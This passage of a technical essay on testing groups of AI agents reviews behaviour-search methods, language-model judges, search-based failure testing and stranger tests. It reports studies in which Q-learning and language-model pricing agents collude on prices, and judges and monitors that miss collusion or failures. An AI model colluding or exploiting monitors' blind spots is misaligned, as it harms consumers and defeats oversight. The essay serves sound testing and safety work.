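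This method misses any behaviour present from the start, such as collusion in every earlier run. It can also miss slow changes. If the tester adds each accepted run to the comparison set, the robot's waiting time can grow by one step with every new version and reach 23 steps after 20 versions without an alarm. Comparing every version with the original runs would catch the change, but it would also keep flagging harmless changes the tester has already accepted.

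### Terry's search for unlisted behaviours

People who watch the agents can recognise a behaviour that nobody had listed. Terry combined this with a search for variety, called Monte Carlo Mature Emergence Search (MCMES). A group is "mature" if its reward is above a threshold, which filters out groups that mostly move at random.

For each system, Terry first ran 150 to 400 rounds of automatic tuning to find learning settings that worked well. Terry then retrained agents ten times with each of the 16 best settings, so that both the settings and the random starting point varied. The researchers filmed each group above the threshold five times and sorted the videos into behaviours by hand. In Pistonball, where a row of pistons rolls a ball across the screen, the researchers found nine behaviours with five pistons. These included a "wave", in which the pistons keep a hill behind the ball, and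 "crowdsurfing", in which they carry it along in a moving hollow.

Terry reports over a hundred behaviours in 12 systems, most of them previously unknown to the environments' developers. The search also exposed unknown bugs in most of the environments. Varying the settings clearly helped, since among the systems with more than two behaviours, only one group of settings, in Harvest, produced all of that system's known behaviours. Terry therefore doubts conclusions from studies that used only one group of settings, such as the AI Economist's simulations of tax policy.

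The count is less impressive than it sounds. The thesis's table adds up to 86 behaviours, not over a hundred. The 12 systems are eight environments and four variants, and 63 of the 86 behaviours come from four versions of Pistonball. The detailed lists for those versions contain only 35 different names, and 22 of these are sequences such as "ramp then wave". Counting each name once leaves 58 behaviours across all the systems. Terry says the evidence that most of the behaviours were unknown to the authors is anecdotal, and reports no check of whether other people would sort the videos the same way.

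The count also doesn't show that the search was complete. In a game where knights and archers fight zombies, one strategy appeared only once among 72 recorded observations. The archers fired so that no zombie could reach them without crossing a stream of arrows. A standard way to estimate the chance that the next observation will show a new strategy is to divide the number of strategies seen only once by the number of observations, which gives 1 in 72 here. The real chance could be higher, because several recordings can show the same trained group.

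The reward threshold is a bigger problem for a safety tester. MCMES discards groups with low rewards, so it would probably discard the robots stuck in the doorway. A tester looking for failures should also watch some of the low-reward groups.

Terry suggested automating the sorting, and later researchers worked on similar problems. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to match descriptions of agents' behaviour to a list of categories or propose new categories. Six people then accept or reject the proposed categories. The researchers also measured how well the model agreed with people and checked whether fresh descriptions still required new categories. In *CEDAR* (2026), one language model repeatedly rewrites a simulated system, and another scores the resulting behaviour against a stated goal. This can find ways to produce a behaviour that someone has already described,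 but it does not search for unlisted ones.

### How reliable language-model judges are

Reading long records takes people a lot of time, so testers often use a language model as a judge. Judges can do well if they know exactly what to check. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge with a written list of subgoals agreed with people at a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 to 0.92. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

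κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raw agreement between judges can make their labels look more reliable than they are. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026) used two judges to label 360 runs. The judges agreed 80% of the time on whether a team had reasoned wrongly from the available evidence, but kappa was only 0.17, which implies that they would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance. People checked only 12 of the runs.

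Human readers also disagree on difficult questions. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for invented values in long multi-agent transcripts. Their agreement with each other was 0.398. The judge's agreement with their majority vote was higher, at 0.707, probably because a majority vote evens out individual differences.

Judges have more trouble when the evidence is spread across a long record. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), people labelled 200 records of coding agents. Judges agreed well with them on specific checks, such as whether an agent had damaged its environment, but struggled to decide whether its actions as a whole had followed the instructions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges could barely distinguish real from false success on one benchmark, with an AUROC no higher than 0.65 even when they had the full task specification. They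 tended to treat long sequences of actions as evidence that an agent had finished the task.

Splitting a record into shorter pieces creates a different problem, because it can hide behaviour that develops slowly. *Human Values Matter* (2026) used GPT-5 to label seven listed behaviours in a simulated community, one three-day window of the log at a time. A betrayal that took two weeks to develop might look harmless in every window. GPT-5 also had no label for any behaviour outside the list.

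In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated methods can explain a failure after it happens. They collected 220 failed runs, mostly from multi-agent systems. Among methods that only read the records, the best named the responsible agent 65.9% of the time and the decisive step 30.3% of the time. Without the agents' inputs, these figures fell to 56% and 19%. Rerunning the system from suspicious steps raised accuracy on the decisive step to 33.3%. The methods used older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better. A tester should still save each agent's inputs as well as its outputs.

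A judge may also notice a problem that never reaches the tester. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a single agent that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers found 23 defects in 100 conversations, and the automated check that decides whether a conversation passes caught none of them. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these, 114 described problems with confirming an order or tracking the cart, but the scoring form had no category for them, so the judge put 113 under "brand voice". The automated check did not use the judge's scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

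An "other" category would let a judge report such problems, but only those it recognises. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that, on one task, even strong Claude models could not tell colluding runs from honest ones by reading the transcripts unless they first saw a few examples of that kind of collusion. With examples from a different task, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

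Judges can also raise false alarms, which matter most when failures are rare. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge caught 61 of 62 breaches of confidentiality by agents with memory, but also flagged 95 of the 793 records that contained no breach. If a tester uses this judge on 10,000 records, of which 10 contain a breach, it will probably flag all 10, along with about 1,200 harmless records.

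If the tester knows the judge's hit rate h and false-alarm rate a, the share of flagged records f gives an estimate of the true failure rate:

(f − a) / (h − a)

If a judge with h = 0.98 and a = 0.12 flags 15% of records, the estimated true rate is about 3.5%. The correction doesn't work for the ordering agent's automated check. The check flagged none of the 100 conversations, good or bad, so f, h and a are all zero and the formula gives 0/0.

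Testers therefore need people to read a random sample of the records that the judge did not flag. If they read 300 records and find no failures, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate among unflagged records, provided the readers would recognise a failure.

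## Choosing and searching the configurations to test

Once a tester has a failure criterion, they must choose which configurations to run, because most groups of agents have far too many to test them all. The tester can spread the runs evenly over the possible configurations, or use earlier results to search for ones that are more likely to fail. An even spread makes it clear which conditions the test covered, while a search usually finds more failures per run.

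### Listing the factors

A factor is one thing the tester can vary, and its levels are the values to try. A tester of pricing agents might start with this list:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Number of sellers | 2, 3, 5, 10 |
| Delay before rivals see a price change | none, an hour, a day, a week |
| Communication | none, public forum, private messages, both |
| Memory of past prices | none, a day, a month, unlimited |
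| Goal in the prompt | profit, sales, market share, profit within competition law |
| Different models among the sellers | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Demand | steady, seasonal, growing, erratic |
| Costs | equal, one cheap seller, one expensive seller, changing |

Levels are most useful if they lie on both sides of a suspected boundary. Three sellers can behave very differently from five, while nine probably won't behave very differently from ten. The tester also has to rule out impossible combinations, such as two sellers that run on three different models.

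Eight factors with four levels each make 4⁸ = 65,536 configurations. If each run took a minute, running every configuration once would take about 45 days, and running each one ten times would take more than a year.

### Covering arrays

A covering array is a list of configurations that includes every combination of levels for any two factors, or any three, without including every full configuration. Here is one for three factors with two levels each:

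| Run | Sellers | Rivals see price changes | Private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | immediately | no |
| 2 | 3 | after a week | yes |
| 3 | 5 | immediately | yes |
| 4 | 5 | after a week | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their levels, so four runs cover every pair, while testing every configuration would take eight.

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Eight factors with four levels each form 28 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, which makes 448 combinations to cover. One run covers 28 of them, so the minimum is 16 runs. But a 16-run array can handle at most five four-level factors, so in practice the tester needs a few dozen runs. One standard array has 32 runs and includes each of the 448 combinations exactly twice.

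Covering pairs is a good strategy if most failures depend on only one or two factors. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined failures in ordinary software (medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database). One or two factors were enough to trigger 70% to 97% of the failures, depending on the system, and no failure needed more than six.

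It is unclear whether this holds for groups of agents. A four-run array would have worked for the eight versions of the stag hunt that Yasir and colleagues built from three factors, because any such array would have included at least one of the three versions in which agents settled for plants. But the four runs in the table would miss collusion that occurs only among three pricing agents that see price changes immediately and can send private messages. Covering every combination of settings for each set of three factors would take at least 64 runs with the full list of eight factors.

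Testing with an array also assumes that a faulty combination fails on every run. Suppose a pair of levels causes a failure in only 20% of the runs that include it. The 32-run array includes that pair twice, so there is a 64% chance (0.8²) that neither run fails. Seven such arrays, or 224 runs, would include the pair 14 times and reduce the chance of a miss to 4.4%. Using a different array each time is best, because it tests the same pairs alongside new levels of the other factors.

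When a failure occurs only some of the time, the array also loses most of its advantage over choosing configurations at random. If the pair always fails, the 32-run array is certain to reveal it, while 32 random configurations have a 13% chance of missing it. If the pair fails 20% of the time, 224 random configurations have a 6% chance of missing it, only slightly higher than for the seven arrays.

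### Refining around a boundary

When some configurations fail and others don't, the tester can look for the boundary between them. Suppose three sellers collude whenever their discount factor is at least 0.667, the lowest value at which a cartel can last. The tester doesn't know this threshold and tries 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The sellers collude only at 0.7 and above, so the boundary lies between 0.6 and 0.7.

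The tester then tries the midpoint, 0.65, where the sellers compete. The next midpoint is 0.675, where they collude, and the one after that is 0.6625, where they compete. After eight tests, the tester knows that the boundary is between 0.6625 and 0.675. An evenly spaced sweep with the same precision would have taken 33 tests.

Random failures can make this method search the wrong range. If the sellers collude in only 60% of runs at 0.675, a single run there has a 40% chance of showing competition. The tester would then search between 0.675 and 0.7 and miss the real boundary. With five runs at each value, the chance that all five runs at 0.675 show competition is about 1%. If the failure rate rises gradually, there may be no boundary to find, but the tester can still look for the point where the rate passes a chosen level, such as 10%.

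With two factors, the tester can divide the map of configurations into squares, test the configurations at the corners, and subdivide only the squares whose corners give different results. A boundary that runs steadily across a 4 × 4 grid passes through only four to seven of the 16 squares. But this method misses any faulty region that fits inside one square, because all four corners are clean. A finer starting grid makes this less likely but takes more runs.

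### Genetic search

Search-based testing uses an optimisation method to look for failures. A common choice is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and changes the highest-scoring configurations. For example, to find out when two delivery robots block each other at a doorway, a tester could vary the doorway's width and each robot's distance from it, and score each configuration by the number of steps for which the robots stand still.

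1. The tester generates 50 random configurations, runs them and records their scores. Most score zero. In one, with an 80 cm doorway and robots starting 5 m and 9 m away, a robot waits for two steps. In another, with a 150 cm doorway and both robots 7 m away, they hesitate for one step as they pass.
2. The algorithm selects parents, favouring configurations with high scores.
3. Crossover combines the parents. Here, one child gets the 80 cm doorway and both 7 m distances, so the robots meet in the narrow doorway and get stuck.
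4. Mutation makes small random changes, such as moving one robot from 7 m to 7.2 m.
5. The tester runs the children, replaces the lowest-scoring configurations with better ones and returns to step 2.

The search works because the parents' scores carry some information about the failure. If the tester recorded only whether the parcels arrived, all 50 configurations might get the same score, and the algorithm would do no better than random sampling until it happened to find a failure. The same would happen if the faulty region had a sharp boundary and runs just outside it looked completely normal.

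### Predicting failures before running them

Running every candidate can be slow, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, used the records from an agent's own training, which list thousands of configurations and whether the agent failed in each. Their tool, INDAGO, trains a small neural network on these records to predict failure from the configuration alone. It then searches for configurations with a high predicted chance of failure and runs the agent only on those with the highest.

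INDAGO can search with a genetic algorithm or by hill climbing. Hill climbing makes several altered copies of one configuration, keeps the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats. INDAGO can also calculate which setting has the greatest effect on the prediction and change that one. In a parking task, for example, turning the car to face away from its space might turn an easy start into a failure.

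Across the parking task, a walking-humanoid task and a self-driving task, INDAGO found 50% more failures than a method that generated many random configurations and ran those with the highest predicted chance of failure. The failures INDAGO found were also more varied.

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, extended the tool to search for variety directly. Their version, INDAGO-Nexus, scores each candidate separately on its predicted chance of failure and its distance from the configurations already selected. In the parking task, it found fewer failures than INDAGO (a median of 10 compared with 14.5) but more distinct types (7 compared with 5). It also found more types for the self-driving car, but not for the humanoid.

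A newer tool, DreamTest, predicts how the whole episode will unfold. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, trained a model on the step-by-step records that INDAGO ignores. Given a new configuration, the model predicts the agent's action, the next state, the chance that the episode ends there and the chance that it ends in failure. It repeats this step by step to produce an imagined episode, whose score is

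Σₜ (probability that the episode ends at step t) × (predicted chance of failure at step t)

Suppose an imagined episode has a 20% chance of ending at step 1, 40% at step 2 and 40% at step 3, with predicted failure chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 at those steps. Its score is (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.58. DreamTest averages the scores of several imagined episodes and uses the result to rank configurations.

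Xu and colleagues allowed each method 50 real runs per task and counted only failures that were not already in the training records. Using its best search method for each task, DreamTest found 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 with the humanoid and 12.2 with the self-driving car. The best competing predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 respectively, though the difference with the humanoid could be due to chance. Random testing found fewer than one in parking or with the car, and at most four with the humanoid.

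Imagining the episode helped most with the car, where failure depends on a long interaction with the road. It made almost no difference with the humanoid, whose starting posture largely determines whether it falls. This suggests the method could suit groups of agents, whose failures often build up through interaction. However, these three tools have been evaluated only on single agents, and a model of a group would also have to predict how each agent responds to the others.

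### Searching for failures between agents

*Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MASTest, an early testing tool designed for groups of agents. MASTest changes an agent's action at a critical moment and observes how the group responds. It searches for varied behaviour, both by individual agents and by the team. It found 71% to 300% more failure patterns than the comparison methods in a cooperative navigation task, and 50% to 500% more in the game StarCraft II.

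Forcing an agent to act differently tests whether the group can recover from a mistake, but it doesn't show that the agent would ever make that mistake by itself. A tester who finds a failure this way should look for a starting state that leads to the same failure without interference.

Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for episodes in which agents receive very unequal rewards. They measure equality with Jain's fairness index:

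J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

where xᵢ is agent i's total reward. If three agents earn 6 each, J is 1. If two earn 6 and the third earns nothing, J is 144/216, or about 0.67. An episode counts as a failure if J is at or below a threshold, which was 0.67 or 0.80 depending on the task.

FairTest is a genetic algorithm that works on recorded episodes. For crossover, it finds two episodes that contain roughly the same situation and joins the start of one to the end of the other. For mutation, it returns to a recorded step, slightly changes the agents' positions and speeds, and runs the rest of the episode again. It favours episodes that have a low fairness index or that a predictor expects to be unfair. It also favours episodes in which the agents were uncertain which action to take, because an agent that gives two actions almost equal probability may switch between them after a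 tiny change.

Before each round of the search, FairTest also filters a large pool of candidates. It mainly keeps those that no other candidate beats on both predicted unfairness and uncertainty. In a game where three predators chase one prey, this filter raised the number of failures found from 1,046 to 4,523 for one set of agents.

The reported gains are probably too large, because the comparison leaves out some of FairTest's runs. Every method had a budget of 18,000 episodes, but FairTest also ran 7,500 candidates in each of its three rounds, or 22,500 more episodes. Its reported 20,592 failures in a food-gathering task exceed the 18,000-episode budget. If all 40,500 episodes are counted, FairTest's failure rate in the predator task is about 11%, still well above the 5% for random testing. But in a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, its rate falls to 2.8%, slightly below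 the 3.0% for GMT, a competing method that generates unusual starting states.

The predictor's inputs also leave it less to predict, because they include each agent's total reward, which is enough to calculate the fairness index directly. The predictor can save runs when FairTest joins two recorded episodes, but not for the candidates in the pool, which have already been run.

### Running a test only when agents disagree

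*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) uses disagreement between agents about expected reward, a signal that exists only in groups. Cooperating agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same total from the same starting state. If one expects 100 and another expects 20, at least one is wrong, and they may be about to act on incompatible plans.

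Their method, DisQ, works with agents that learn Q-values, the estimates of future reward that the pricing agents in Calvano and colleagues' experiment also used. For each agent i, DisQ takes the highest Q-value in the starting state s, written Qᵢᵐᵃˣ(s), and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ over all pairs i < j of |Qᵢᵐᵃˣ(s) − Qⱼᵐᵃˣ(s)|

With three agents that expect 100, 90 and 20, D is 10 + 80 + 70 = 160. The tester runs the episode only if D exceeds a threshold λ. To set λ, Gross and colleagues measured D in 25 starting states and chose a value that D should exceed in about 10% of states. Calculating D requires no simulation, so skipping a state takes almost no computation.

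The DisQ experiments used four environments. In Simple Spread, two to six agents try to cover all the landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent knows the destination and has to guide another that can move. In Coin Collector, agents gather coins on a grid, and in Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was among roughly the lowest 5% in random testing.

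The researchers added DisQ to random sampling and to a genetic algorithm. They also compared agents with separate neural networks and agents that shared one. These results show where DisQ helped and where it didn't:

| Environment and networks | Random | Random + DisQ | Genetic | Genetic + DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, separate | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread with 2 agents, separate | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
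| Simple Spread with 3 agents, shared | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Coin Collector, separate | 5.6% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, separate | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

Each percentage is the share of completed runs that failed. In Speaker Listener with separate networks, the genetic algorithm with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs. Random testing found 1,250 in 25,000 runs.

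DisQ can also steer the search away from failures. With three agents that shared a network in Simple Spread, it lowered the genetic algorithm's failure rate from 20.7% to 5.9%. It was unreliable with partly trained agents too, because their Q-values were still poor estimates. No method helped much in Knight Wizard Zombies. The agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in reward in that game, compared with 7% in Simple Spread with two agents, so searching over them can achieve little.

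DisQ's largest limitation is that it checks only the start of an episode. Gross and colleagues examined 291 failures of two agents with separate networks in Simple Spread. D was above the threshold at the start in 22% of them, rose above it only later in 59%, and never exceeded it in 18%. D can stay below the threshold in a failure because agents can agree perfectly about the future and all be wrong.

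Checking D throughout the episode would catch more of these failures, but the tester would have to run every episode and would get many false alarms. With separate networks, D exceeded the threshold at some point in 82% of failed episodes and 38% of the others. With a shared network, the figures were 26% and 25%, so the check was useless.

A tester also needs access to each agent's Q-values. Language-model agents don't normally produce any, and an outside company may not share its agents' values. A similar test would be to ask language-model agents to predict the group's result before they start, but their answers may not reflect what guides their actions.

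### Designing scenarios that expose weaknesses

Some methods look for situations in which an agent does worse than it could. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, tested TiZero, which learned to play simulated 11-a-side football over 45 days of training. Their method, MADRID, searches for starting positions of the players and the ball from which another policy would do better than TiZero.

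The researchers measure this gap as regret:

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is the average result for the team named first when it plays against the team named second from the same position. A goal for the first team counts as 1, a goal against it as −1, and no goal as 0. If the reference team usually scores against TiZero from a position where TiZero can't score against a copy of itself, the regret is close to 1. The 51 reference policies were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programmed bots.

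MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas and keeps the position with the highest regret for each combination of area and reference policy, 8,160 in total. It repeatedly picks a stored position, moves the players and ball slightly, and plays the new position four times with each team. The new position replaces the one stored for its area and reference policy if it has higher regret. Storing positions by area makes the search cover the whole pitch instead of returning thousands of versions of one mistake.

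TiZero turned out to pass to players who were clearly offside, shoot into its own goal and struggle to tackle opponents who ran slowly. In about 90% of the positions MADRID found, a reference policy that was weaker overall did better than TiZero. On random positions, TiZero was slightly better than the reference policies on average, so it would have looked strong in ordinary testing.

Regret also helps to exclude impossible tasks. If no policy can score from a position, the regret stays low unless TiZero concedes a goal when playing against itself. But the measure depends on the reference policies, because a weakness they all share produces no regret. The stored scores are likely to be too high, since MADRID keeps the highest of many averages, each over only four plays, and some of those will be high by luck. A tester should replay the final positions many times before estimating how often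 TiZero fails in them.

### How a search can mislead

A search that starts from known failures may find them again. When Xu and colleagues combined DreamTest with a genetic algorithm for the self-driving car, the search produced 36.8 failures per 50 runs on average, but 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the training records. Ranking fresh random configurations with the same predictor found more than three times as many new failures as the genetic algorithm did. Even a new failure may be a near-copy, because a configuration counted as new if any setting differed after rounding to four decimal places.

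The training records can also be out of date, because the agent kept learning after it failed. Xu and colleagues reran recorded configurations with the final agents, and the result changed for 2% of configurations in parking, 8% with the humanoid and 10% with the car. The parking figure is low because failures were rare, but about 60% of the recorded parking failures had become successes. Some results may have changed by chance, but a tester should rerun old failures before using them to guide a search. In a group, updating one agent can make the records of all the others out of date.

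Many failures can come from one fault. If two robots jam whenever the doorway is narrower than 90 cm, a search might report jams at 89, 88 and 87 cm as three failures. Grouping failures by what the agents did, as Bartlett and colleagues do, gives a more useful count, but the count depends on how similar two episodes must be to share a group. Random sampling can find a wider variety of failures than a guided search. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), random sampling covered 65% of the failure groups for one of five applications, compared with 60% for the best guided method.

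Finally, a search can produce settings that are impossible or would never occur. INDAGO checks every change against rules, such as a ban on parking a car in the target space. These rules are easy to break. In Biagiola and Tonella's own illustration of crossover, one car starts at a vertical position of 7.5, although their rules allow only −5 to 5.

A valid setting can still be unrealistic. Football players could stand anywhere on the pitch, but some of MADRID's arrangements might never arise in a match. The tester can check whether a failure still occurs in a more ordinary setting, for example by moving the players towards positions from real games. An unrealistic setting may still reveal a real weakness, such as mishandling the offside rule.

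### Getting a failure rate from a search

The share of failures in a search is not the failure rate in use, because the search deliberately chooses dangerous configurations. A tester can correct for this by weighting each run:

weight = (probability of the configuration in real use) / (probability of the configuration in the test)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

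Gross and colleagues ran two agents with separate networks in Simple Spread from 5,000 random starting states, and 291 (5.8%) led to failure. DisQ would have selected about 500 of these states, of which 65 (13%) led to failure. Of the other 4,500 or so, 226 (about 5%) did.

Suppose a tester doesn't know these rates and runs 800 states that DisQ selects and 200 that it rejects. At the rates above, the tester would see about 104 failures in the selected states and 10 in the rejected ones. The raw failure rate is 114/1,000, or 11.4%, almost twice the true rate. Selected states make up 10% of real use but 80% of the test, so each has a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Each rejected state has a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The corrected estimate is

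(104 × 0.125 + 10 × 4.5) / 1,000 = 5.8%

The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. One failure in a rejected state counts as much as 36 failures in selected states, so the result depends heavily on just ten runs. The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 1,000 random runs.

Searching improves the estimate only if it concentrates on the states where most failures occur. If half the runs from selected states failed and one in 1,000 from rejected states did, dividing the runs the same way would give a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for random sampling.

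No weighting can correct for configurations that the test could never include. A tester who ran only the states that DisQ selects would miss 226 of the 291 failures and have no data for estimating their number. The tester also usually can't calculate how likely a genetic algorithm was to choose a particular configuration, because each generation depends on earlier results.

The simplest approach is therefore to keep a separate random sample of configurations from real use. If none of those runs fail, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate, whatever the search finds. The tester can use the remaining runs for the search and treat the failures it finds as faults to investigate rather than as a measure of how often failures happen.

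## Testing with different partners and opponents

An agent's partners are part of its configuration, like the number of sellers in a market or the width of a doorway. Developers often test agents only with copies of themselves or with the partners they trained with. These tests measure how well one particular group works together, but the same agents can behave very differently with other partners.

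### How agents adapt to familiar partners

Suppose a developer trains a red and a blue delivery robot together until they no longer jam in a doorway. One has to wait while the other goes through, but it doesn't matter which. In half the training runs the red robot learns to wait, and in the other half the blue robot does. Every pair delivers its parcels, so the original pairs have a 100% success rate in tests.

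A customer then buys a red robot from one training run and a blue robot from another. There is a 50% chance that their habits are compatible, a 25% chance that both go first and jam, and a 25% chance that both wait forever. The expected success rate is therefore half what it was, although neither robot has changed.

This happens because an agent learns only from the situations it meets in training, and its partner helps determine those situations. A red robot whose partner always goes first gets no practice with a partner that waits. As the two settle into a routine and explore less, the range of situations shrinks further. More tests with the same partner won't reveal the gap, because that partner keeps producing situations the robot has already practised.

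### Collusion that disappears with strangers

Pricing agents can depend on their training partners in the same way. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt the market from Calvano and colleagues' experiment and trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers for 2 million steps each. They then switched off learning and exploration and paired sellers from different training runs, which they call a stranger test.

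They measured the result with a collusion index:

index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

An index of 0 means sellers charge the competitive price, here about 1.47, and 1 means they charge the monopoly price, about 1.92. With their own partners, the sellers' index averaged 0.669, or a price of about 1.78. Across 2,000 random pairings with new partners, the index fell to 0.134, or a price of about 1.53. In 7.4% of those pairings, prices were below the competitive level.

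Sellers from different runs had often settled on different prices, but the index was still only 0.138 when the researchers paired those that had settled on the same price. A better explanation for the low index is that each seller had practised with only a few of the 225 possible combinations of last period's prices. As exploration faded, each pair kept returning to the same few combinations, and the sellers' estimates for the rest stayed close to their starting values or reflected a handful of tries. A new partner soon charges a price that produces a combination the seller has little or no practice with, and the seller's response is then close to arbitrary.

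The sellers did just as badly against nine simple programmed opponents, with an average index of 0.155. Even against an opponent that always charged the monopoly price, the index reached only 0.22. Another opponent kept its price high until a seller undercut it, then charged the competitive price for ever. Of the 2,048 trained sellers, 77% undercut it within four periods and so lost a profitable arrangement.

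These results also change the interpretation of the punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices in 98% of pairs. But in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other seller also cut its price after a forced *increase*, which a cartel would have little reason to punish. In 914 pairs, every possible starting point led back to the same price or repeating cycle of prices, so the sellers would have returned there after any disturbance. A tester who forces a price cut should therefore force a price rise as well, because a reaction to the cut shows that the rival responds to past prices, but not that it is defending a cartel.

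Whether a seller profits from cheating also depends on how cleverly it cheats. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best possible plan, calculated against each frozen partner, raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. In five further pairs trained until their strategies were stable, the gain was 10.4%. The high prices had lasted partly because neither seller had tried the plans that would have earned it more.

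The stranger test is less reassuring if sellers keep learning after release. When Calvano and colleagues paired strangers and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. A test that stops soon after the new partners meet would miss this recovery.

### Language-model sellers with mismatched partners

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether collusion between language models survives when the sellers differ. They used the same kind of market with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. They prompted each seller to maximise its discounted profit and gave it the product's cost, a discount factor and up to 100 rounds of past results. The prompt did not mention collusion, and the sellers could not send messages.

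A patient seller had a discount factor of 0.95, while a short-sighted one had a discount factor of 0 and cared only about the current round. Keppo and colleagues ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. They stopped a run once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. That rule detects agreement between prices, not high prices, so the collusion index is a useful addition. The table applies it to their average prices:

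| Sellers | Rounds until the run met the rule | Price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 195.1 | $1.80 | 0.73 |
| Two short-sighted | 159.0 | $1.47 | 0.00 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 140.8 | $1.62 | 0.32 |
| Two patient, one unable to see the other's prices | 151.2 | $1.58 | 0.23 |
| Two patient, one a smaller model | 458.4 | $1.78 | 0.67 |
| One patient, one frozen Q-learning seller | never | $1.51 | 0.07 |
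| One patient, one Q-learning seller that keeps learning | never | $1.58 | 0.24 |
| Three patient | 208.3 | $2.00 | 1.00 |
| Four patient | 542.1 | $1.63 | 0.42 |
| Five patient | never | $1.51 | 0.26 |

Differences in patience or information between the agents clearly lowered prices, but a difference in model size hardly lowered them. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model held a fairly steady price and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it. A developer can't assume that agents won't collude just because they differ.

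The results for larger groups depend on the benchmark. Keppo and colleagues report that five sellers charged only 3% more than the competitive price, but that compares them with the competitive price for two sellers. More sellers compete harder, and the study's demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31 for five, so the $1.51 they charged was about 15% above it. The same formula gives a monopoly price of exactly $2.00 for three sellers, which is what three sellers charged. The index in the table uses benchmarks for the actual number of sellers. If anything, it is too low for the runs that never met the rule, because Keppo and colleagues report only the lowest price in the final round for those runs.

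The stranger test also makes the failure to collude with Q-learning sellers less surprising. Keppo and colleagues suggest that a Q-learning seller can't interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. But the frozen seller had trained with another Q-learning seller, and sellers trained this way mostly fail to collude even with Q-learning sellers they didn't train with. Collusion may therefore have failed because the partner was unfamiliar rather than because it used a different algorithm. The seller that kept learning had only 1,000 rounds, far fewer than the tens of thousands that Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed to adjust to a new rival.

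A different model can change the conclusion again. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged $2.31 on average. Mismatched patience lowered the price to $2.00 and unequal information lowered it to $2.09, but both prices were still above the monopoly price of $1.92. A simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered the two patient sellers' price to $1.04, just above the product's cost of $1. These results come from only five runs per combination.

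### Cartels that need a willing partner

Other behaviours appear only when an agent interacts with certain other agents. For example, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs a simulation in two versions. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the one-agent version, in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and tries to end with as much money as possible. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. The one-agent version has no rival sellers, so a model has no opportunity to join a cartel, however many times the test is repeated.

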